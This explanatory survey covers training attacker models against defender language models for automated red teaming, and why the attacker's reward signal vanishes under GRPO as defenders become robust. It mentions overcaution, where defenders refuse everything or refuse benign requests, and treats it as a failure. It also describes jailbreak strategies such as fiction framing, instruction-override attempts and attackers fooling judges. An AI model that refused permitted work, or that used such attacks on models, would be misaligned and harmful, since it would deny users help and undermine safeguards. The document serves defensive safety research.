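# Vanishing attacker reward when the defender language model becomes robust

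## Training an attacker model and a defender model against each other

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. This training leaves gaps, and searching for them is called red teaming. At first, people did most of this work by writing test inputs by hand. Researchers have since trained language models to do the searching, and some projects train two models together, which is known as co-training. The attacker model writes inputs meant to make the defender model misbehave, and the defender learns to withstand them. Ideally, each model improves in response to the other, but this only works while the attacker succeeds at least some of the time.

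The attacks come in two main kinds. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid, for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction. A prompt injection is text in material a model reads that makes it follow instructions it should ignore. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) separate direct injections, which a user types into the chat to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, which sit in a web page, an email or the output of a software tool. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and explains that the problem is hard to remove because current models enforce no security boundary between an application's instructions and untrusted text in the same prompt.

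### One round of training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a setup simple enough to follow from start to finish. A round goes like this:

1. The training program takes a goal from a fixed panel of 96 harmful requests, which come from a public benchmark called AdvBench.
2. The attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, writes 16 attacks for that goal. Its instructions state the goal and leave the choice of strategy open.
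3. The defender, a smaller model called Phi-4-mini, answers each attack.
4. The judge, a separate classifier, labels each answer a success or a failure for the attacker.
5. Once all 96 goals have had their turn, which makes 1,536 attacks, the program updates the attacker using the judge's labels. The updated attacker then writes a fresh batch and goes through a second update.
6. The program updates the defender on attacks that worked. For each one, it trains the defender to prefer a short refusal over the harmful answer it gave.

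One attack, together with the defender's response and the resulting score, is a rollout. The next round starts with both models slightly changed.

The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, without being shown examples of correct attacks. It makes a batch of attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same goal produces different attacks on different tries, which gives the algorithm attempts to compare. Suppose that 3 of the 16 attacks on one goal succeed. The update raises the probability of the wording in those three and lowers the probability of the wording in the other thirteen. As Tava (2026) explains in a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red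 Teaming*, the algorithm scores each attack relative to the others in its group, so a group with equal rewards, such as one where all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, contributes nothing to the update.

Most of these systems add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Without one, an attacker can start producing unreadable text or settle on a single phrase that happens to score well.

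Judges differ between projects. Some are classifiers like Tava's. Others are ordinary programs, which work well when success is easy to check, such as whether the defender revealed a secret PIN. Others are large language models that grade an answer against a written rubric. The judge may also check the attack itself. In OpenAI's GPT-Red system, Wallace and colleagues give zero reward to any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, because an attacker that could rewrite any part of the scene would not need to find a real weakness.

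### How the two rewards fit together

In the simplest design, one model's gain is the other's loss. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Microsoft's AdvGRPO, uses a judge to give each answer a score A between 0 and 1 for how far it fulfils the harmful goal. The attacker's reward is A plus some credit for the quality of its prompt, and the defender's reward is 1 − A. Leaving aside the credit for prompt quality, an answer that scores 0.8 gives the attacker 0.8 and the defender 0.2, while a flat refusal gives the attacker 0 and the defender 1.

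With only this rule, the defender could easily get a perfect score by refusing everything, which would make it safe but useless. Its training therefore also includes benign tasks, on which it earns a reward for being helpful. Tava does something similar with pairs that favour a real answer to a harmless request over a refusal.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company's plain-language account of its system, points out that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack, and that this is not useful robustness. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a comparison of its own method with another safety technique, LLM-LAT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LLM-LAT eliminated nearly all harmful answers, but the model's compliance with harmless requests on one benchmark fell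 from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues also train the attacker to provoke needless refusals. Half of their 26,000 starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker rewrites these to look suspicious, earning a reward if the defender refuses. They treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the defender's response to every prompt is safe by the reward model's measure. For the proof, they assume that a bare refusal always scores zero, meaning safe but unhelpful, so the defender can guarantee itself an average of at least zero by refusing everything. If some prompt still drew a response that scored below zero, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the average below zero, which contradicts the guarantee. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact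 equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The theorem describes that equilibrium but does not guarantee that an attacker will keep improving long enough for training to reach it.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that the zero-sum version makes the attacker's job too easy. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, so an attacker can win by making the defender produce it, without exposing any safety problem. In the paper's system, AdvGame, the attacker instead gains reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

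For agents that use tools, the attacker's and defender's rewards can be even further from being exact opposites. Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker when its injection succeeds, and the defender for both resisting the injection and finishing its original task. An agent that ignores the injected text but fails at its original task can leave both without a reward.

### Which model learns, and when

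The oldest arrangement freezes the defender's weights while the attacker trains. It dates to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind project that trained one language model to draw offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier set the reward by estimating how likely each reply was to be offensive. Before training, 3.7% of half a million generated questions drew offensive replies. After reinforcement learning with a fairly weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the rate was above 40%, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". This is an example of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to one kind that earns reward.

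Two years later, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to fix this in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model generate a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. They let the attacker make several attempts in a row at the same goal, with extra reward for attacks that differed from its earlier ones. In their jailbreak experiments against GPT-4 Turbo, plain reinforcement learning in the style of Perez and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.02. An untrained attacker succeeded 1% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.24. The full method succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.14. Beutel and colleagues multiplied several rewards together, and they noted in passing that training suffers when any of them gets too close to zero.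 They also warned that an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge instead of the defender, which is a risk in any system with an automated judge.

In both projects, the defender stayed fixed. To use the results, researchers had to collect the successful attacks, retrain the defender on them, and start again with a new attacker or the old one. Paulus and colleagues describe this cycle as standard practice and consider it inefficient and possibly unstable. Liu and colleagues also object that the attacker overfits to weaknesses the defender no longer has.

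Alternating updates shorten the cycle, so each model stays fixed only briefly while the other trains. Tava alternates two attacker updates with one defender update, and Bullwinkel and colleagues switch sides every ten training steps.

With simultaneous updates, both models learn from the same batch. In AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender answers each version twice. A judge picks the better of each pair, and both models are then updated. GPT-Red trains an attacker alongside a population of defenders.

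Liu and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and defender, which saves memory. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks on request will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. The available results give this objection some support. Bullwinkel and colleagues list attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters: 18.8% before either kind of training, 16.8% after the shared-model method and 4.7% after AdvGame. The two methods also differ in several other ways, including the form of the reward, so this gap alone cannot show whether sharing weights makes the defender less safe.

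### Counting successes

The usual measure of the attacker's success against the defender is the attack success rate (ASR), which depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. ASR@1 allows one attempt per test case, while ASR@10 counts a test case as broken if any of ten attempts succeeds.

Take five test cases with ten attacks on each. Four attacks succeed on the first case, one succeeds on the second, and none succeed on the other three. Five of the fifty attacks worked, so ASR@1 is 10%. Two of the five cases broke at least once, so ASR@10 is 40%. Both numbers describe the same fifty attacks. (Tava computes ASR@1 from only the first attack on each goal, which gives the same result on average but with more noise, and reports ASR@8 instead of ASR@10.)

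*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested its best attacker on 560 prompt injection cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker succeeded on 18.3% of cases with one attempt (ASR@1) and on 45.0% within ten attempts (ASR@10). If each attempt had had an 18.3% chance of success on every case, ten attempts would have broken about 87% of the cases. The actual figure is about half that, so the successes must have been concentrated in some of the cases. The average success rate can therefore look healthy even when the attacker fails every attempt on most cases, as it did here on 55% of them.

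When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the attacker's average reward during training is also its ASR@1 on the training goals. The drop in ASR that a developer welcomes is therefore a drop in the reward the attacker learns from.

### When the defender wins

As the defender improves, successful attacks become rarer and more groups of attempts receive only zero rewards. To handle this, Tava updates the attacker only if at least 64 of the 1,536 attacks belong to groups with mixed results, and ends the run after six skipped updates in a row. None of Tava's three runs ended this way, but the defender in those runs was a small model and the attacker kept finding successful attacks. Against a much stronger defender, the attacker can go unrewarded from the first step. Yin and colleagues found that a small attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6-Terra had no successes at the start and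 still had an ASR@10 of zero after training.

The defender then loses its training signal too. Tava updates the defender only when a round has produced at least four successful attacks, because it trains the defender on those attacks. In a design that rewards the defender with 1 − A, every response to an attack earns close to the full reward, so the rewards no longer distinguish a robust response from one that only faced a weak attack. Training on benign tasks can continue, but it does not reveal new weaknesses. The rewards look the same whether the defender has no serious weaknesses left or has many that this attacker cannot find. In the second case, those weaknesses remain unpatched.

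## How the attacker's learning signal disappears

An attacker can learn nothing from thousands of failures, because of how the training algorithm turns rewards into weight updates. Many projects that train attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attack relative to the others in its group. If all the attacks in a group earn the same reward, for example because they all failed, the attacker learns nothing from that group.

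### Scoring an attack against its group

Suppose the attacker writes K attacks for one goal, and attack i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation come from the K rewards in that group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

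When all K attacks fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. The numerator is 0 − 0 for every attack, so every advantage is zero. When all K succeed, the numerator is 1 − 1, so every advantage is again zero. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the labels are valid in both cases, but GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

One success among 16 attacks changes this. The mean reward is then 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give a formula for rewards with only two values: a success gets √(failures ÷ successes), and a failure gets −√(successes ÷ failures). A success therefore counts for more when it is rare in its group. In a group with eight of each, the advantages are only 1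 and −1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a lone success carries as much weight as the 15 failures combined.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards, so giving the attacker a reward of 100 for a success instead of 1 leaves the advantages almost unchanged.

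### How rare informative groups become

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attack on a goal has a chance s of succeeding, the probability that a group of K attacks is informative is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The term (1 − s)^K is the chance that every attack fails, and s^K is the chance that every attack succeeds. Against a robust defender, s^K is negligible and (1 − s)^K approaches 1. The table shows the results for 96 goals per step and groups of 16 attacks, as in Tava's setup, assuming every goal is equally hard.

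| Chance that one attack succeeds | Chance that a group is informative | Expected informative groups among 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 78 |
| 1% | 15% | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5 |

In the last row, the attacker writes 1,536 attacks and gets one or two informative groups. Each of these almost certainly contains a single success, with an advantage near 3.9. The signal inside an informative group is therefore still strong, and the main loss is that such groups become rare. Tava's minimum of 64 attacks for an update is four informative groups. On the same assumption, the average number of informative groups falls to four when s is about 0.27%.

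Real goals vary in difficulty, which further reduces the number of informative groups. Suppose the attacker succeeds 10% of the time overall. If that rate holds for every goal, about 78 of the 96 groups are informative. If the attacker instead always succeeds on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, its average reward is the same but no group is informative. Training can push a model in this direction. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on models that operate phone apps, reports that groups with equal rewards tended to become more common during training, and attributes this to coarse rewards and increasingly predictable behaviour.

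Larger groups help only to a limited extent. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate the success rate below which most groups carry no signal. It is 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32, so doubling the group size only halves the threshold. At a success rate of 0.1%, half the groups would carry a signal if each goal had about 693 attacks. With 96 goals, that is more than 66,000 attacks per step, each of which needs a response from the defender and a verdict from the judge.

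Another option, known as dynamic sampling, is to discard the groups with equal rewards and draw new ones. This works when a fair share of the training problems are of medium difficulty. But against a strong defense it would discard almost the whole batch, according to *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on prompt injection with the same lead author as *Climbing the Hill*.

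Groups with equal rewards are also common outside red teaming. In a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems with groups of 8, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Some of those groups may have contained only correct answers, in which case losing the signal is harmless, whereas an attacker facing a robust defender gets equal rewards because all its attacks fail.

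Loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when updates have stopped having any effect, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. If an attacker's reward curve stays near zero, it could be learning slowly or not at all, and counting the informative groups at each step helps to tell which. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every attempt failed and found that it correlated strongly with worse performance (r = −0.86). A weaker model fails on more problems anyway, so the correlation cannot show that the missing signal caused the poor performance.

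### What normalisation changes

The simplest of the older policy-gradient methods multiplies the direction that would make an attack more likely by the attack's reward. Failed attacks have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing, so the expected update is the success rate s times the average direction for successful attacks. If that average direction stays about the same size, a drop in s from 10% to 0.1% makes the expected update a hundred times smaller.

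A common refinement subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Aphale and Liu show that, for success rate s and group size K, the average squared advantage is then s(1 − s)(K − 1)/K, and the expected squared size of the update is at most a fixed multiple of this average. For groups of 16, the average falls from 0.084 at a success rate of 10% to 0.00094 at 0.1%, a 90-fold drop.

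GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the decline smaller. It sets the average squared advantage to about 1 in every informative group and leaves it at 0 in the others. The average over all groups is therefore about equal to the share of informative groups, which falls from 81% to 1.6%, or about 51-fold. Normalisation gives each rare success more weight, but groups with no successes still provide no signal.

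The extra weight also has a drawback, because it applies equally to successes that the model should not learn from. Wang and colleagues study this in mathematics, where a model may guess the right option on a multiple-choice question. GRPO rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct argument. For an attacker, a mistake by the judge would have a similar effect. If one attack in a thousand works, and the judge wrongly labels one failure in a thousand as a success, about half of the apparent successes are errors. Each error would usually be the only apparent success in its group and would get the full advantage of 3.9.

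### What still moves the attacker

The attacker's weights can still change when all advantages are zero, because the training objective usually contains other terms that still produce gradients.

*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* shows that when all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO's objective for that group reduces to the penalty for drifting from the original model, also called the reference model. At the start of training, the attacker and the reference model are identical, so the penalty leaves the attacker unchanged. Later, it pulls the attacker back towards the reference model. In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong direction for red teaming, because the reference model is a general-purpose one that has no knowledge of effective attacks.

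Some projects add an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, and the bonus encourages a wider spread. This gives the attacker more chances to find new attacks, but it rewards variety of any kind. Yin and colleagues warn that when successes are scarce, the bonus can dominate training until the attacks turn into incoherent text. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran into this problem when tuning AdvGRPO. When they capped the bonus's strength at 0.10, the attacker's entropy stayed moderate, but with a cap of 0.15 it rose sharply and the attacks became incoherent.

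Secondary rewards can also keep the attacker updating. AdvGRPO rewards prompt quality based on whether an attack stays faithful to its goal, follows the assigned strategy and reads coherently. A well-written attack can still earn full marks for quality even if the defender refuses it every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each kind of reward separately, add the results together and normalise again across the whole batch. If the scores for harmful answers are all equal, the second normalisation scales up the differences in prompt quality, which then determine the entire update. The attacker gets better at writing prompts, which may or may not bring it closer to a successful attack.

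Such a reward can help indirectly when the obstacle lies in the attacker itself. One AdvGRPO attacker, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 reasoning model, started with a 0% success rate against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench goals. It often identified the task as writing an attack and held back. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a reward for committing to the task in its reasoning, and the model stopped holding back after about ten steps. Its success rate eventually reached 79.1%, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from this reward because their ablation study covers other parts of the system.

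The optimiser can keep changing the weights even without a useful gradient. It carries over momentum from earlier updates, and many setups also apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Aphale and Liu suggest that both can gradually weaken abilities the model already had.

None of these forces steers the attacker towards a successful attack. An attacker that keeps changing while its reward stays at zero may be exploring or forgetting what it had learned.

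### The entropy spiral

Training on rare successes can also make later successes even rarer. In *PISmith*, Yin and colleagues describe this problem with standard GRPO. Against a strong defense, only a few attacks succeed, and the update reinforces their particular wording. The attacker overfits to them, so its attacks become more alike and its entropy falls. It is then less likely to find a new kind of successful attack, and later updates reinforce the same narrow patterns. Eventually its attempts no longer differ in any useful way, and the gradient vanishes.

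Yin and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. With standard GRPO, the attacker's average reward stayed near zero while its entropy collapsed. Its final ASR@1 averaged 5% across 13 benchmarks, and its ASR@10 averaged 13%. The same attacker did far better once the researchers added an entropy bonus and gave extra weight to rare successes, which suggests that the collapse contributed to the poor results rather than both having a common cause.

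Yin and colleagues also argue that the many failures dilute the few successes in the update. This argument needs qualifying, because GRPO gives a lone success in one of *PISmith*'s groups of 15 a weight of about 3.7, as much as the 14 failures combined. Dilution makes more sense across the batch, because the update averages over many groups with no successes. Even in a group with both successes and failures, half of the total weight goes towards suppressing failures, and as they note, a failed attack offers little guidance on how to succeed.

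Aphale and Liu measured a similar cycle in more detail, though in models that write code instead of attacks. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked examples for varying lengths of time, then switched to GRPO with groups of 8. The version trained longest on the examples began with the highest success rate, 18.7%, and the lowest entropy. Its success rate fell to 8.5% by step 50 of GRPO and to 2.0% by step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups have equal rewards. A larger model from another family started at 35% or above, stayed well above these low rates, and did not collapse.

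At success rates of 18.7% and 8.5%, the formula still predicts that at least half of the groups are informative. A lack of signal is therefore a better explanation for why the model's performance stayed low than for why it began to fall. The model's chance of solving a problem within ten attempts fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200, then partly recovered to 33.1% by step 400.

### Sparse reward, cold start and the stranded attacker

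An attacker with almost no reward may be in one of three states, which call for different responses.

Under sparse reward, the attacker usually fails but occasionally succeeds. In the table above, a success rate of 1% leaves about 14 informative groups per step, so the algorithm still has successes to reinforce. More attempts, or more weight on the successes, can therefore help. The main dangers are slow progress and the entropy spiral.

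In a cold start, the attacker has no successes against the defender. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues trained an attacker against GPT-5-nano, then tried it on GPT-5.6-Terra, a stronger model. It failed in all 1,800 attempts. Giving successes extra weight cannot help, because there is no positive advantage to multiply. An entropy bonus may change what the attacker writes, but there is still no success to reinforce. Yin and colleagues therefore train the attacker against progressively harder defenders, so that it can already succeed occasionally against each new one.

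They add that 1,800 failures do not prove that success is impossible. If every attempt had the same chance of working, that many failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.17% (the 95% confidence limit). At that rate, about one in 38 groups of 16 attempts would be informative. The boundary between sparse reward and a cold start therefore depends partly on how many attempts the developer can run.

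A stranded attacker has succeeded in the past, but the defender has since learned to block the attacks it relies on. This is difficult for the attacker because its range of attacks has already narrowed. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their trained attacker almost always presented harmful requests as part of a thriller or crime novel. They explain that GRPO rewards whatever approach works reliably and provides no gradient towards alternatives. If a defender then learned to refuse requests framed as fiction, nearly all of such an attacker's attempts would fail. This is an inference from how the attacker learns, since the experiment measured the narrowing against a frozen GPT-4.1 and did not test what happens after a defender learns to block the approach.

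A stranded attacker could be less likely to succeed than an untrained one, because it has concentrated on an approach that no longer works, while the untrained model tries many approaches, one of which may occasionally work. The penalty for drifting from the reference model might help a stranded attacker by pulling it back towards its earlier variety. When reward is sparse, however, the same penalty holds back an attacker that is starting to find attacks that work.

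### An earlier relative in image generation

Researchers encountered a similar problem in generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. These systems train a generator, which produces fake images, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability D that an image is real. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare this setup to their own attacker and defender, which have opposing rewards.

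In the original formulation, the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated sample is real. When the discriminator easily spots the fakes, D is close to zero and the loss saturates, meaning it becomes almost flat. Its slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before conversion into a probability, has size D, so if D is 0.001, the generator gets a gradient of only 0.001. The standard fix is to have the generator maximise log D instead. The slope is then 1 − D, or 0.999 in the same example, so the gradient is largest when the discriminator easily spots the fakes.

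This fix works because the gradient passes through the discriminator. Even when the discriminator confidently rejects an image, small changes to the pixels change its score, and the generator can use this to improve. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning usually have no access to the defender's gradients, so they send it text and observe what happens. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Learning to Inject* that a prompt injection typically either succeeds or fails, and random attempts almost never succeed, so standard optimisers have no gradient to follow.

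Anyone who holds the defender's weights can compute gradients through it. The GCG attack uses these gradients to raise the probability that a model begins its answer by agreeing to help. Chen and colleagues consider that probability a weak guide for prompt injection, where the defender must call a particular tool with exactly the right details. An attacker that sees only success or failure gets less information. Rewriting the loss cannot help it as it helped the generator, because when all sixteen rewards are zero, any formula that depends only on the reward gives sixteen identical numbers.

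## What happens to attacker reward in real co-training runs

Five co-training projects from 2025 and 2026 describe how the attacker fared, and none reports a full run in which its reward fell to zero and stayed there. In theory, a defender that improves fast enough will cut off its attacker's learning signal. The reward fell and levelled off in Microsoft's AdvGRPO, while in OpenAI's GPT-Red the attacker's success rate dipped and recovered. In Tava's runs it mostly rose. The projects also differ in how strong the attacker was at the start, how much training each side received and what counted as a success.

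### AdvGRPO: the defender catches up

Before co-training, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. This raised its success rate on AdvBench goals from 23.3% to 79.1%. They then paired it with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender and trained the two in alternation for up to 500 steps.

At first the attacker earned high rewards and the defender performed poorly. As the defender learned to give safer answers, the attacker's reward fell. Both rewards then fluctuated as the models adapted to each other, before settling after about 500 steps. The defender stayed helpful on benign requests throughout, so its improvement did not come from refusing everything.

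The attacker's published reward curve doesn't reliably show how often its attacks still worked, because the reward combines a harmfulness score for the defender's answer with a prompt-quality score at half weight. The combined reward can therefore settle well above zero even when few attacks succeed. The defender's safety score on harmful requests is more informative because it depends only on the harmfulness score.

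Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the defender from the point where the harmfulness score levels off, because neither model improves after that and more training could fit the defender too closely to the attacker's narrow set of strategies. But that defender was still vulnerable to attacks from other sources. After training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker, it gave harmful answers to 21.2% of the adversarial prompts in WildJailbreak, a jailbreak benchmark, and to 24.0% of those in DAN, a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild.

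### Does the attacker need a head start?

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the defender dominates if both models start from scratch, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new strategies. They add that a capable attacker also helps the defender learn, because it makes the defender's rewards vary from the first step.

They tested the effect of the head start by repeating the training without giving the attacker one. Each version ran for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the ASR against the finished defender across the three runs.

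| Benchmark | With attacker pre-training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 7.1% ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 32.1% ± 16.9 |
| DAN | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 3.1% ± 2.2 |

All four averages are better with pre-training, but the spreads overlap. On WildJailbreak, the gap of 10.3 percentage points is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The wide spread without pre-training might mean that the attacker started learning in some runs and not in others. However, WildJailbreak results varied almost as much (30.4% ± 14.9) when Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the pre-training but stopped normalising each kind of reward separately.

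The ablation also supports their explanation only indirectly, because it measures the finished defender rather than the attacker's reward during training. All the runs were stable, in the sense that the defender remained helpful. The attackers without pre-training were weak, but the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models already succeeded on 15.8% and 23.3% of AdvBench goals against GPT-4.1, so the experiment provides little evidence about a true cold start.

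A comparison of attacker sizes suggests the same thing. The defender trained with the 7-billion-parameter attacker had an attack success rate of 31.7% on WildJailbreak, compared with 21.2% with the larger attacker, though each figure comes from a single run.

### GPT-Red: dips and recoveries

Each iteration of Wallace and colleagues' self-play loop starts with a task for the defender, such as searching the web or working on code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, usually the output of a tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to leak a password. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result, within a limited number of queries. Once the attacker submits a final version, the program discards the trial runs and checks that the attack obeys the rules. It then inserts the attack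 into the task, lets the defender continue from there, scores both models and updates them.

The trial runs probably make zero rewards less common. In a test with a frozen attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that revising one attack over several queries succeeded more often than using the same number of queries for independent attempts. The attacker often also receives the probability of each word in the defender's response, which can indicate whether a failed trial came close to succeeding.

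To study how the two models affect each other, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller, controlled experiments in which the attacker tried to make the defender disobey its system or developer instructions. The attacker started as an internal model trained only to be helpful, and the defender as a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate dipped and recovered during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute the dips to the defender learning to block a strategy, after which the attacker switched to another. Simple attempts to override the instructions appeared early, while more complex attacks, such as text imitating the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

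Dips and recoveries could also mean that the two models are cycling through the same strategies. The defender might lose its ability to block an old attack while learning to block a new one, and the attacker could then return to the old attack without having learned anything new. To check whether the attacker was improving, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers and defenders saved at different points in training against each other. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, including the early ones. If the attacker had only been adapting to the latest defender, it should have become worse against some of the older ones.

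The defender also improved fairly steadily on held-out robustness tests, and it ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers. These results come from the controlled experiments, not the full-scale GPT-Red run, which used a population of defenders and about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

Wallace and colleagues expect this to continue, with each more robust GPT model giving the next attacker a better learning signal. This can only work if the attacker sometimes breaks the new model, and Yin and colleagues' small attacker failed to break GPT-5.6-Terra.

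### CHASE: more successes, each worth less

An attacker can succeed more often and still receive less reward. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 attacker and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 defender over three long rounds. In each round, the attacker trained against a fixed defender, and then the defender trained on the successful attacks. The attacker received no example jailbreaks and had to discover its own.

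| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's raw ASR | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Convincingness of the answers, out of 5 | 4.79 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Attacker's StrongREJECT score | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Defender's StrongREJECT score under five other attack methods | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The raw ASR counts any answer that is not a refusal. StrongREJECT is stricter, because it also asks whether the answer would be of any use to someone with harmful intentions. Its formula is

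score = (1 − r) × (c + s − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

On BeaverTails, one of the two sets of harmful requests in the evaluation, the defender answered more attacks in round 3 than in round 1, but the overall score fell. In round 1, it answered 52% of the attacks, with average ratings of 4.83 and 4.66. Those answers scored about 0.94 each, for an overall score of 0.49. In round 3, it answered 82% of the attacks, but the average ratings dropped to 1.80 and 1.45. Each answer then scored only about 0.16, for an overall score of 0.13.

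The attacker's training reward is closer to the strict measure than to the raw one. Markasserithodi and colleagues multiply a score for getting past the defender, based on the same three ratings, by a score for how well the answer fulfils the original request. An attacker that softens the request enough to avoid a refusal therefore earns almost nothing for the bland answer it gets. They conclude that the attacker could no longer get past a hardened defender while keeping the original intent.

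The attacker's score roughly halved after the first round and then changed little. On JailbreakBench, one of the two sets of requests, it was 0.311 in round 2 and 0.306 in round 3. The reward therefore did not vanish, and because it is graded, the attacker could still learn from differences between weak successes. The raw attack success rate (ASR) alone would have made the attacker seem to be winning.

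CHASE also ran into equal rewards on the defender's side. The defender refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests and complied with nearly all of the attacker's successful rewrites. Its attempts at any one prompt therefore earned similar rewards, which left GRPO little to learn from. After the GRPO stage, the defender refused 48% of the rewrites, up from 0%. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many more responses, picked the best refusals and trained the defender to imitate them. For prompts the defender never refused, another model wrote the refusal.

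An attacker with no successes has no equally simple remedy. Any competent model can write a good refusal on request, but writing a working attack on a robust defender requires first finding a weakness. This difference is one reason to take Bullwinkel and colleagues' explanation seriously, even though their ablation is inconclusive.

### Tava's runs: the attacker keeps winning

Tava's rules for skipping updates never took effect. In the first study, all three runs completed 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates without skipping any. Every iteration in the follow-up also produced an attacker update.

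In the first study, the median success rate in training rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three, even though the defender was training too. The share of informative groups rose from 39% to 89%. If all goals had been equally hard, those success rates would have made about 50% of groups informative at the start and nearly 100% at the end. The shortfall suggests that the attacker found some goals much easier than others. Even the worst batch had 40 successes in 1,536 attacks.

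The training schedule may explain why the defender never caught up. In each round, the attacker took up to 128 optimiser steps, while the defender took only about 12, with a learning rate one-tenth as high. In the follow-up, the defender fitted the attacks in its training data but did not learn to stop new ones. From round 8 onwards, it favoured the desired response more strongly than the untrained defender did on all of the last 20 training pairs in each update, yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attacks still succeeded late in the run. Tava cautions that more extensive defender training could change the outcome.

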